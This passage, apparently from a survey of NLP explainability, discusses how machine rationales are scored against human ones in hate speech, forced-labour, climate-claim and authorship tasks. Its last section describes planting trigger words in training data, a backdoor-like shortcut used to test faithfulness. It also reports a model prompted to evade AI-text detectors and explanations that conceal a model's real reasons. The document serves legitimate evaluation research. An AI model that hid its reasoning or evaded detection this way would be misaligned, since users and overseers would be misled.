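Soft rationales address a fault in majority voting, which treats a word marked by one of three annotators the same as a word that nobody marked. Muscato and colleagues argue that imposing a single majority view could silence people who recognise subtle forms of harm. But preserving a minority's marks does not ensure that their interpretation is scored fairly.

The post about immigration shows the difference. There are several ways to score a selection of words against a soft rationale. One extends IoU by comparing the two weights for each word i. If hᵢ is the share of annotators who marked the word, and mᵢ is 1 if the machine marked it and 0 otherwise, then:

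soft IoU = Σ min(hᵢ, mᵢ) / Σ max(hᵢ, mᵢ)

The table scores each annotator's own rationale as if a machine had produced it, followed by the union of all their marks.

| Rationale | IoU with majority rationale | Soft IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (hateful) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Annotator 2 (offensive) | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Annotator 3 (hateful) | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Every word that anyone marked | 0.67 | 0.70 |

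Soft scoring is fairer, narrowing the gap between annotators 1 and 2 from 0.44 to 0.11, but the three annotators stay in the same order, with the dissenter last. The union also scores higher than annotator 2 and about as high as annotator 3, although it mixes reasons for two different labels. Only a machine that gave each word exactly its share of the votes would score 1, and it would do so without reproducing any one annotator's reasoning.

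Muscato and colleagues' models behaved in much this way on the post. SRA trained on majority rationales highlighted the same six words as annotator 1 and labelled the post hateful. SRA trained on soft rationales highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked and labelled the post offensive. The researchers present this as a sign that soft training captures more diverse reasons. But the soft model gave the offensive label a probability of 0.7 and the hateful label 0.3, whereas the annotators had favoured "hateful" by two to one.

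A soft weight also does not show why people disagreed. A weight of 0.33 may mean that one annotator noticed a coded insult the others missed, that one has a stricter idea of hate speech, or that one dragged the cursor too far. The word deserves more weight in the first case, reflects a genuine dispute in the second, and should be left out in the third. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement is noise, and that soft scores are unstable when there are few annotators. With three annotators, one changed mark moves a word's weight by a third, and Sullivan and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed how much the marks depend on which three people make them.

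Muscato and colleagues class AUPRC as a "soft" score, which can also cause confusion because ERASER calculates it against hard human rationales. A high AUPRC calculated that way does not show that a model has captured disagreement among annotators.

Soft scoring is a valid test of whether a method highlights words roughly in proportion to how many annotators would mark them. This could help dataset builders find posts that divide people, or help a platform decide which posts need more than one moderator. A high score is weak evidence that an explanation gives a good reason to call a post sexist, because the number of people who mark a word does not determine what sexism means.

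Comparing a machine's rationale only with those of annotators who chose the same label would avoid mixing competing interpretations. The soft model labelled the immigration post offensive, so its highlights would be compared only with annotator 2's, and its IoU would be 0.89 instead of 0.67. The majority-trained model labelled the post hateful and would score 1.00 against annotator 1 and 0.83 against annotator 3. Both models' highlights would then closely match those of annotators who chose the same label, but the platform would still have to decide whether the post is hateful.

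## Forced-labour reports and climate claims: one method compared across tasks

Agreement figures for fact verification, reviews and hate speech come from different annotators, models and formulas, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them is due to the task. Brandl and Eberle (2024) reduced this problem in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* by applying one procedure to several tasks. Their extended 2026 version, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, covers three tasks: judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, finding signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking claims about the climate.

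Brandl and Eberle tested Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, language models whose weights anyone can download. Each model labelled a text and then picked out the words that led to the label. These words are called an extractive self-explanation because they are taken from the input. The researchers then compared them with a human rationale and calculated kappa.

LIME computes its scores by measuring how the model responds to altered texts, whereas a self-explanation is just more text from the same model. It may resemble a human rationale because the model has learned how people usually justify a label.

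### Kappas on the three tasks

The forced-labour articles come from RaFoLa, a corpus annotated by researchers and domain experts. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, lists eleven indicators of forced labour, including excessive overtime, debt bondage and the retention of identity documents. An article can show several indicators, and the annotators marked the supporting phrases or sentences for each one separately. A passage about confiscated passports, for example, is evidence only for the retention of identity documents.

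The climate claims come from Climate-Fever, which applies FEVER's approach to claims people have actually made about the climate and pairs them with sentences from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle collected human rationales for just over 100 of these claims. The table shows how well the four models' highlights agreed with the human rationales.

| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
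| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

These figures are easier to interpret alongside agreement between people. On English review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73 in Jørgensen and colleagues' study and roughly 0.4 in Jakobsen and colleagues'. The models' agreement with people on reviews is therefore about as high as the agreement within some groups of people. On the climate claims, agreement between people was only 0.36, and the models' agreement with people was between a third and two-thirds of that.

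RaFoLa's annotators had an overlap of 0.73 with each other, but this figure may exaggerate how far the models are behind people on forced labour. It is a plain overlap, not a kappa, and plain overlap can be much higher, especially if it counts partial matches as full ones. The models probably do lag behind people on abuse of vulnerability, where the best model reached only 0.17, but the size of the gap is unknown.

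### Indicators with telling keywords

Within RaFoLa, the kappas range from 0.12 to 0.48, although the type of text, the models and the procedure are the same. Brandl and Eberle looked at which words people and models marked most often, and the kappas probably vary because some indicators have telling keywords. An article about excessive overtime usually mentions hours, shifts or days without rest. One about violence may contain "beaten" or "raped". People and models looking for these indicators will probably mark the same words.

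Abuse of vulnerability has no distinctive vocabulary. Suppose an article says: "The men came from villages with no other work. None of them could read the contract. The foreman knew that their visas had expired." One annotator might mark the expired visas, another the unreadable contract, and a third the foreman's knowledge. Under the ILO's guidance, a worker's vulnerability counts only if the employer takes advantage of it. The evidence is therefore a relationship between facts in different sentences, and annotators can reasonably mark different parts of it.

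Even when an indicator has a clear keyword, a person and a model can mark different amounts of text around it. Suppose a person marks "forced to work 16 hours a day" in a 500-word article and a model marks only "16 hours". Both point to the same fact, but recall is 2/7, and F1 and kappa are both 0.44, close to the best result for excessive overtime. Differences in how much text each model marks may also help explain why the four models' kappas for that indicator vary so widely.

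The keyword explanation fits the four indicators, but four are too few to confirm it. A direct test would measure how concentrated the human marks are on a few words for each of the eleven indicators, then check whether that concentration predicts kappa. Even if it does, keywords would predict agreement, not the quality of an explanation. For example, in an article about nurses who choose to work 16-hour shifts for extra pay, "16-hour shifts" is the obvious phrase to highlight, but the nurses are not victims of forced labour.

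### Length, difficulty and purpose

Brandl and Eberle conclude that agreement depends heavily on text length and task complexity. Length matters because a long article can report the same fact several times. Suppose a 500-word article mentions excessive hours in five places, using ten words each time. If a person and a model each mark one of the five at random, they choose the same one a fifth of the time, and the average kappa is 0.18. Every highlight is correct, but the average is barely higher than the best score for abuse of vulnerability.

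But text length alone cannot explain the results. Agreement differs greatly between indicators, even though the articles all come from one news corpus and some mention several indicators. The climate texts, each a claim with a few sentences of evidence, are usually much shorter than a news article, but their kappas are among the lowest.

Chance overlap is also more likely in short texts. For example, the claim "Arctic sea ice is recovering" might be paired with this invented evidence: "The summer minimum was larger in 2013 than in 2012, but the long-term trend is downward." One person marks "long-term trend is downward". Another marks everything from "larger" to "downward", because the contrast shows why one better year is not a recovery. Both consider the claim false and mark the decisive words, but their F1 is 0.50 and their kappa only 0.20. Kappa is lower because the second person marked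 three-quarters of the sentence, so much of the overlap could have occurred by chance. In the overtime example, both highlights covered a tiny part of a long article, so correcting for chance made almost no difference.

Task difficulty is harder to separate from disagreement between people. To check a climate claim, a reader must relate two texts and sometimes decide whether partial evidence is enough. This can make the verdict harder to reach, but it also gives people more ways to justify it. Brandl and Eberle compare highlights only for texts that the model labelled correctly. This excludes the clearest failures but keeps cases where the model reached the correct verdict for a poor reason.

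The purpose of a text probably matters too. People write reviews to express an opinion, so even a short sentence often contains several evaluative words. A journalist reporting on a factory fire may mention locked doors and unpaid wages only in passing, and a Wikipedia editor writing about sea ice was not trying to answer a particular claim. This could explain why agreement is higher on reviews than on the other two tasks. It doesn't explain the differences between indicators, because the texts for all of them are news articles. Telling keywords could explain both the differences between tasks and those between indicators.

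The choice of score can also create a difference between tasks. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, compared token F1 on three tasks: classifying sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. One of their explanation methods was integrated gradients, which adds up how the output responds as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual text. They selected the highest-scoring words in each text, up to the average share of words that people had marked for that task.

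If the person and the machine each mark a share g of the words, random marking gives an F1 of g, and kappa is (F1 − g) / (1 − g). The last column of the table gives this kappa for the English results for integrated gradients with the smaller of two RoBERTa models.

| Task | Share of words marked by people | Token F1 | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20.1% | 0.374 | 0.22 |
| Same meaning | 50.4% | 0.529 | 0.05 |
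| Answer in a passage | 10.4% | 0.421 | 0.35 |

Question pairs have the highest token F1 but the lowest score after the correction, barely better than chance. The sentiment figure is less exact than the others because many sentences have more than one gold rationale and the score uses the closest match. The model also matters. With the larger RoBERTa, F1 for finding an answer fell from 0.421 to 0.180, and the approximate kappa from 0.35 to 0.08. That is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst tasks in the table.

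Brandl and Eberle largely avoid this problem by using kappa, and they test four models, so we can see which differences persist when the model changes. The lowest kappa for overtime is higher than the highest for abuse of vulnerability. But the ranges for overtime and climate claims overlap, so the difference between those two depends partly on the model.

### A factual task with low agreement

The models' kappas on climate claims are about as high as those for abuse of vulnerability, and clearly lower than those for physical and sexual violence. This suggests that agreement on rationales does not depend mainly on whether the answer can be checked. If it did, climate claims should do better than forced labour, because whether the Arctic is losing ice does not depend on anyone's values, while judging whether an employer has exploited a worker's vulnerability requires a moral and legal assessment.

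Annotators also agreed little on what to mark in the climate claims. Their kappa of 0.36 is lower than the alpha of 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain, where annotators often disagreed about the label. The comparison is inexact because kappa and alpha are different measures, and HateXplain's annotators marked only posts that a majority had already judged hateful or offensive. Even so, a factual question can produce less agreement on rationales than a social one.

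This complicates Sen and colleagues' contrast between spellcheckers and content moderation. A spelling error has a checkable answer and is easy to locate. A climate claim may also be checkable, but without it being obvious which words are the evidence, while a slur is easy to locate even when people dispute the label. How well overlap works as a measure therefore depends at least partly on whether the evidence is in a few recognisable words, as well as on whether people agree about the answer.

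### Correct labels and familiar data

Brandl and Eberle count only correctly labelled texts, so their kappas don't show how a model explains its mistakes. The restriction makes sense because if a person marks why a review is positive and a model labels it negative, their rationales should differ. But each model gets different texts right, so each model's kappa is based on a somewhat different set. There are just over 100 climate claims, so a model that labels 60% correctly would leave only about 60 to compare.

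*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses simple linear classifiers to identify the words that support each label, and reports systematic differences between the explanations that accompany correct and incorrect predictions. If so, kappas measured on correct predictions may not apply to incorrect ones. The difference might help users spot mistakes, although a user checking a new text would not know in advance whether the explanation accompanied a correct prediction.

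The models may also have seen the sentiment data during training. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has been public since 2013 and is widely used in research, whereas Brandl and Eberle's climate rationales were new. Familiarity could explain some of the gap between reviews and climate claims. It is a weaker explanation for the differences within RaFoLa, because a model that had seen the corpus would probably have seen the articles for every indicator.

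### Whether the highlights describe the model

A highlight can overlap little with human rationales and still contain the information a classifier needs. In *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) used a later release of RaFoLa, which contains 2,800 articles. They trained pairs of small language models, in which the first selects words for each indicator and the second predicts the indicator from those words alone. Across seven types of model, overlap with human rationales was between 0.11 and 0.22, even when the training included human rationales. Sufficiency was between 0.89 and 0.96, on a scale where 1 is best.

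The design partly explains the contrast. The second model learns only from the selected words, so high sufficiency is expected. The overlap score also uses ERASER's IoU threshold of 0.5, so "16 hours", which has an IoU of 0.29 with "forced to work 16 hours a day", would get no credit. Comprehensiveness was much lower than sufficiency, at 0.26 to 0.36, which suggests the articles often contained usable evidence outside the selected words.

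Brandl and Eberle tested the faithfulness of models' self-explanations on reviews and forced-labour articles, but not on climate claims. The highlights the models gave as self-explanations did at least as well as human rationales. The 2024 version of the study also compared the models' highlights with those from layer-wise relevance propagation. The models' highlights were closer to human rationales than those from layer-wise relevance propagation, and about equally faithful.

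Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues are more sceptical in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some objective and some subjective. The self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. The researchers suggest that an extractive self-explanation is the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Their earlier study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), reached a similar conclusion with smaller models and two tasks.

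The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies judged the model's highlights against different standards. Suppose a model's confidence in a label falls by 0.30 when someone removes the human rationale, by 0.35 when they remove the model's own highlight, and by 0.70 when they remove an equal number of the most influential words. The model's highlight is then slightly more faithful than the human rationale, as Brandl and Eberle found, but still misses much of what drives the prediction, as Randl and colleagues found. Human rationales are a modest standard, since Carton and colleagues had already shown that they often do poorly on such tests.

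A model could also get a good result without any special access to its own reasoning. If several models rely on the word "beaten" to detect violence, any of them could identify it as important for the others. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's own highlights predict its behaviour better than another model's highlights do. If they don't, the highlights reflect what competent readers of the text generally rely on and provide little information about that particular model.

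In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) examine sufficiency for explanations written in sentences. These are harder to test than highlights because they may not contain any input words for a researcher to keep or delete.

Randl and colleagues also tested counterfactual self-explanations, in which a model rewrites a text to try to change the label it gave. For an article about excessive overtime, it might change "16 hours a day" to "eight hours a day". Giving the altered text back to the model tests the explanation without a human rationale. The models' first attempts often failed this test, so the researchers generated several different versions and kept one that passed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one valid explanation. On average, the procedure was 16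 times faster than SHAP.

A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative. If the model rewrites the whole article as a report about a well-run factory, the label will change, but a reader won't learn whether the hours, the locked doors or the unpaid wages mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually produced counterfactuals that changed the label but altered far more of the text than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the edits were typically too small to change the label.

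## Telling who or what wrote a text

Researchers can test whether a system identifies the right author by using texts whose authors they know. The reason for the answer is harder to check, as with some grammatical corrections, because the evidence may be a pattern that readers do not notice. People asked for a rationale will still mark something, but what they mark may have little to do with what identifies the author.

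### Evidence spread over a whole text

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite it as a task for which good human rationales are hard to collect, since people use computers for it because they find it difficult. Useful clues include small differences in how often writers use function words, such as "the" and "of", and character n-grams, short sequences of characters such as "ing".

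In an invented example, either Anna or Ben wrote an unsigned text of 2,000 words. Their other writings show how often each normally uses four common words in a text of that length. For a given word, Anna's usual count is a and Ben's is b. If counts vary at random around the usual figure (following a Poisson distribution), a count of k is (a/b)^k × e^(b − a) times as likely if Anna wrote the text as if Ben did.

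| Word | Anna's usual count | Ben's usual count | Count in the text | Times as likely if Anna wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 120 | 100 | 114 | 2.2 |
| of | 60 | 72 | 62 | 2.0 |
| but | 12 | 8 | 12 | 2.4 |
| which | 8 | 14 | 9 | 2.6 |

Each word alone is weak evidence, but if the counts are independent, the four ratios multiply to about 27. Someone who first thought Anna and Ben equally likely to be the author should then be about 96% confident that Anna wrote the text.

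A reader asked to highlight the reasons would probably mark an unusual adjective, a favourite saying or a mention of Anna's home town. A faithful machine rationale would mark all 197 occurrences of the four words, and its F1 against the reader's highlights would be 0. Even these faithful highlights would explain little. The text points to Anna partly because it rarely uses "which", and highlights can't show the five further uses that Ben would probably have added. If the counts were slightly different, the same four words would be highlighted but the verdict would be Ben, so the table explains the verdict better than any selection of words.

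### What untrained readers notice

Machine-written text sometimes contains visible clues, but many readers misjudge which ones matter. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI system had written various online profiles. The human profiles came from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance platform Guru. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated the rest.

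In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback after each answer helped. Yet participants agreed with one another slightly more often than by chance (kappa of 0.07), which suggested that they relied on some of the same misleading cues.

Participants explained one of their judgements, most often by pointing to the profile's content, grammar or tone. People do not always know why they reached a judgement, so the team also calculated which features were associated with a verdict of "AI" and which with profiles that AI had actually written. The table shows some of the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that profiles with the feature were more likely to be judged AI-written, or to actually be AI-written.

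| Feature of the profile | Judged to be AI | Really AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Participants correctly judged what nonsense and repetition showed about a profile's source, but they misjudged grammatical problems, rare word pairs, long words and contractions, each of which indicated the opposite of what they assumed. First-person pronouns and family words made a profile seem human but had no significant relation to its source.

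People noticed some of the valid evidence when they were not asked about authorship. A separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule that classified a profile as AI-written if at least one in three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. One generated profile praised "the snow that we get to ski during the summer". A reader might notice the odd claim but still think a human wrote the profile because it mentions a wife.

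The team then used participants' earlier judgements to select generated profiles that people were likely to mistake for human ones. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be written by humans, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. A detector that highlighted the cues that misled these readers would score well on overlap with them by repeating their mistakes.

### Readers who can tell

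Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who do much better. The study used 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Annotators judged each article, rated their confidence, highlighted clues and explained their decision in a paragraph.

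Four annotators who rarely or never used language models for writing labeled 57% of the generated articles and about 52% of the human ones as generated. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The majority vote of five experts, who often used language models for writing, was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

Frequent use alone did not make someone an expert, however. After one annotator did very well on the first batch, the team recruited ten more people with similar experience. Five passed a short test made of difficult articles, and four of those then labeled at least 90% of the first batch correctly. Results on the first batch therefore overstate the experts' accuracy, since the team used it to choose them. The other four batches are a fairer test, and the single error in 240 articles is still impressive.

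The two groups also gave different reasons. Non-experts treated any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, while experts knew which words language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". In the invented sentence "The garden's ephemeral blossoms are a testament to patience", a non-expert might mark "ephemeral" and an expert "testament", even if both correctly say that AI wrote it. A detector that highlights only "ephemeral" would then have an F1 of 1 against the non-expert and 0 against the expert.

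The experts' reasons appear to be informative, but the evidence is mixed. Russell and colleagues turned the experts' clues into a written guide and gave it to GPT-4o, which they had asked to explain its decisions. The share of generated articles it caught rose from 42% to 78%, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to about 11%. The guide did not help o1, another OpenAI model, catch more. When the team told o1-pro to write articles that avoided the listed clues, the experts' majority vote was still right every time. Either o1-pro failed to avoid the clues or the experts also used others they had not listed.

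### Testing annotators before using their rationales

Using only rationales from readers who gave the right answer does not exclude bad rationales if most of the right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose readers either recognise the source or guess between two equally likely options. On average, there are then as many lucky guesses as wrong ones, so if the readers' accuracy is p, the share of their correct answers that are guesses is (1 − p)/p. The table applies this simplified model to several groups. The lecturers' figures come from a study of German academic writing summarised in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026).

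| Readers | Accuracy | Correct answers that would be guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' main experiments | 52% | 93% |
| Russell and colleagues' non-experts | 53% | 90% |
| University lecturers | 61% | 65% |
| Russell and colleagues' experts, individually | 91% | 10% |

The lecturers show that a relevant profession is a poor substitute for a test, and self-assessment is not much better. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of news texts more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.35, so familiarity accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Overall, participants could not distinguish human from generated news. They improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then got worse after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". Rationales from the end of a long session may therefore be worse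 than those from the middle.

Researchers know who or what wrote each text, so they can measure annotators' competence directly, which they can't do with hate speech. But they need to measure it on the kind of text the gold rationales will cover. One of Russell and colleagues' experts caught at least 87% of generated articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro wrote to avoid detection. The annotator had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. An annotator who qualified as an expert on one model's writing could therefore give misleading rationales for the next model's.

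Expertise may still help people identify text from newer models. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that an informed reader correctly identified the source of 108 of 120 introductions to research articles, some written by humans and some by Anthropic's Claude. The reader had studied guidelines on how such introductions are structured and a summary of the study's insights. The result comes from only one person and one kind of text, so it shows that detection was possible, not that it is common.

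Even competent readers may not agree on a single gold rationale. Russell and colleagues' experts each favoured particular clues. Only one noticed that language models kept inventing people called Emily or Sarah, while another looked for unnatural quotations. A majority vote on the highlighted words would discard the names, although they appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It would be fairer to accept a match with any one proven expert's rationale, much as FEVER accepts any complete set of evidence.

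Annotators also differ in how much they mark. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), a study of low-quality machine writing, one annotator marked about 3 passages per text and another about 10, and the second annotator's passages were longer. At those averages, even if the second annotator had marked every word the first did, the F1 between them would be only about 0.38.

Overlap with the rationales of proven experts could be informative under these conditions, but it remains largely untested. Russell and colleagues' annotators highlighted clues, but Creo and Ranganath (2026) report in *Show, Don't TELL* that the dataset contains the annotators' written comments without the highlighted spans.

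### Detectors that give reasons

Creo and Ranganath built a detector, TELL, that marks passages and explains why each suggests a human or machine author. In one generated text, it flagged a description of a file-sharing system with two servers, one of which was also the client. A reader can check this contradiction without trusting the detector. Five language models compared TELL's explanations with the experts' comments on criteria including concreteness and plausibility, and chose TELL's 72.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that TELL's reasons are better than the experts', because no people took part in the comparison and TELL's training had rewarded explanations that another language model rated as credible.

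Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, trained a small detector on explanations by GPT-5, keeping only those that came with the right answer. The detector reached 95.3% accuracy on their test set. Like keeping only human rationales with correct labels, this filter can let through bad reasons for right answers. They also checked that the detector's reasons generally supported its verdicts. That check is useful, but a reason such as "it mentions her family, so a person wrote it" supports its verdict and is still a bad argument.

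Some clues also support either verdict. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that people use fluency and formality as signs of both human and machine authorship. Two readers could therefore highlight the same polished sentence and reach opposite conclusions. Sometimes there may be nothing to highlight. Creo and Ranganath examined some of their detector's failures and often found no specific sign of who had written the text.

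### Patterns nobody knew about

Sen and colleagues point out that human rationales are a poor standard for systems meant to find patterns people have missed, and that machines already outperform experts in some fields. Counting function words, for example, would have failed at once as a method if readers had needed to agree that "which" was a clue to authorship. Low overlap is therefore no reason to reject a discovery, and rewarding overlap would favour systems that find what people already believe.

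Sen and colleagues also reject tests of simulatability, or whether people can predict a model's output from its explanations, for such systems. This part of the argument is less convincing, because simulatability requires people to understand a pattern but not to have believed in it beforehand. A person who had never suspected that "which" mattered could learn the rule from an explanation, count the word in new texts and predict the model's answers.

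A surprising explanation may of course be wrong. Someone who compares 1,000 words in the work of two writers with identical habits, and accepts differences at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about 50 false discoveries. Several checks can separate these from real patterns without using human rationales:

- Count the feature in new texts by known authors. If Anna really uses "which" less often than Ben, the difference should appear in work that played no part in finding it.
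- Hold the subject constant. Russell and colleagues gave each human article a generated partner with the same title, so a difference between the two was less likely to reflect the topic.
- Select or change texts according to the feature and see whether judgements change as predicted. Jakesch and colleagues did this with human readers when they selected profiles that should seem human, and the same approach can test a claim about a model.
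- Teach the pattern to people who did not know it and measure whether they become more accurate on new texts.

The first check, counting, shows whether a pattern exists, while the third, changing a text, shows whether a model uses it. A detector might highlight "Sarah" because the name is common in generated articles, yet classify the article the same way when someone changes the name to "Ruth".

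A pattern that passes these checks can still stop working. Russell and colleagues found that o1-pro tended to use the names of real people instead of inventing characters named Emily or Sarah, so these names, which had helped identify articles by GPT-4o and Claude, were of little use for identifying articles by o1-pro.

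## Whether overlap shows what the model relied on: planted cues and rationale training

Changing "Sarah" to "Ruth" in a detector's input and checking whether its output changes shows whether it relied on the name. Scoring token overlap doesn't involve such a test. It only compares the words an explanation highlights with those a person marked, and the model may have used neither set.

### Three sets of words

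For any classified text, there are three sets of words to keep apart:

- U, the words the model used to reach its output;
- M, the words the explanation highlights;
- H, the words people mark.

Token overlap compares the machine rationale (M) with the human rationale (H), and faithfulness compares M with the words the model used (U). People often want to compare U with H, to find out whether the model relies on the same evidence as a person would, but neither measure does this directly. Treating U as a set is a simplification, because a model weights words differently and uses them in combination, but it is enough to work out what a score can mean.

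*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) sets out the possible combinations. The table applies that analysis to text.

| Words the model relies on | Explanation | Overlap with the human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| those people mark | faithful | high |
| those people mark | unfaithful | low |
| other words | faithful | low |
| other words | unfaithful | high or low |

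A high overlap score can come from an unfaithful explanation that highlights sensible words and hides the model's bad reason for its prediction. If a model relies on the wrong words, a faithful explanation gets a lower score for showing them, even though a developer needs to know about them. A low score can also come from an incomplete human rationale, as it often does in fact verification.

Wang and Wang demonstrated the problem using a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which they could calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to the output. An explanation passed their check if the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box drawn around the digit. They then gave a pixel in the top left corner a large weight for all ten digits. This raised every digit's score equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images that passed the check fell from 100% to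 0%. The explanation described the classifier's calculation exactly both before and after the change, although one could object that an explanation of which digit won could leave out the corner pixel, since it never affected that choice.

They conclude that researchers should blame such a mismatch on the model, not the explanation. This holds only if the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful explanation of a sensible model also gets a low overlap score.

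A simple inequality shows how much depends on faithfulness. Let d(A, B) = 1 − IoU be the distance between two sets of words, so that identical sets have a distance of 0 and sets with no words in common have a distance of 1. For any three sets:

|d(M, H) − d(U, M)| ≤ d(U, H) ≤ d(M, H) + d(U, M)

Suppose an explanation has an IoU of 0.8 with the human rationale and 0.9 with the words the model used. The corresponding distances (1 − IoU) are 0.2 and 0.1, so by the triangle inequality the IoU between the model's words and the human rationale must be between 0.7 and 0.9. If the explanation's faithfulness is unknown, that IoU could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the explanation is perfectly faithful, it contains exactly the words the model used, so its overlap with the human rationale measures how well the model's words match the human ones, which evaluates the model rather than the explanation method.

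### Planting a known cue

Researchers usually don't know which words a model used, but they can train one on data containing a cue they planted. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They were concerned with shortcuts, rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. They cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

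The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a new word for each label that appears nowhere in the original data.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert one of the new words at a random position in each, and set the label according to that word, whatever the rest of the text says. Add these copies to the training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain a planted word. The first model should get nearly all of them right and the second only half, which confirms that the planted word is needed for the answer and that the first model uses it.
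5. Apply each explanation method to the first model and check whether it ranks the planted word highest.

The team also used two-word cues, including a version in which the order of the words determined the label. They planted the cues in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the planted texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

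The table shows the average share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews from SST. "Gradient size" measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's numerical representation, ignoring the direction of the response.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
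| Input × gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will be faithful to another. Input × gradient works well for the LSTM but usually misses the cue in BERT. Gradient size is almost perfect for BERT but finds only about half of a two-word cue in the LSTM. Settings also affect the results. Changing the blank baseline in integrated gradients from zeros to BERT's masking symbol raised the method's score on single words from 0.29 to 0.71.

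On real reviews, the methods can contradict each other. In one example from Bastings and colleagues, gradient size gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, while input × gradient and LIME gave it the lowest. Comparing these highlights with a human rationale could show which looks more sensible, but not whether BERT had learned to associate the name with good films.

### The same highlights against two standards

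An invented example shows how far overlap and faithfulness can diverge. A team plants the nonsense word "zilp" in positive reviews and "vorn" in negative ones. The trained model classifies "A superb and zilp moving film" as positive. If the team replaces "zilp" with "vorn", the model's answer changes to negative, even though the praise remains. A person unaware of the experiment would mark "superb" and "moving" as the reasons for a positive label.

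| Explanation marks | F1 with the human rationale | F1 with the planted cue |
|---|---|---|
| "zilp" | 0 | 1.00 |
| "superb", "moving" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "superb", "zilp" | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| all six words | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The explanation that identifies the cue has the lowest overlap with the human rationale, and the one that conceals it has the highest. Correcting for chance does not help, since "zilp" gets a kappa of −0.29 against the human rationale, below the 0 for highlighting the whole sentence.

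Swapping "zilp" for "vorn" changes the answer, which shows that the planted word outweighs the rest of the review. The example is simplified, though, because "superb" may still have a small influence. Unplanted words may also have a small influence in the procedure used by Bastings and colleagues, so they check only whether the planted words rank highest.

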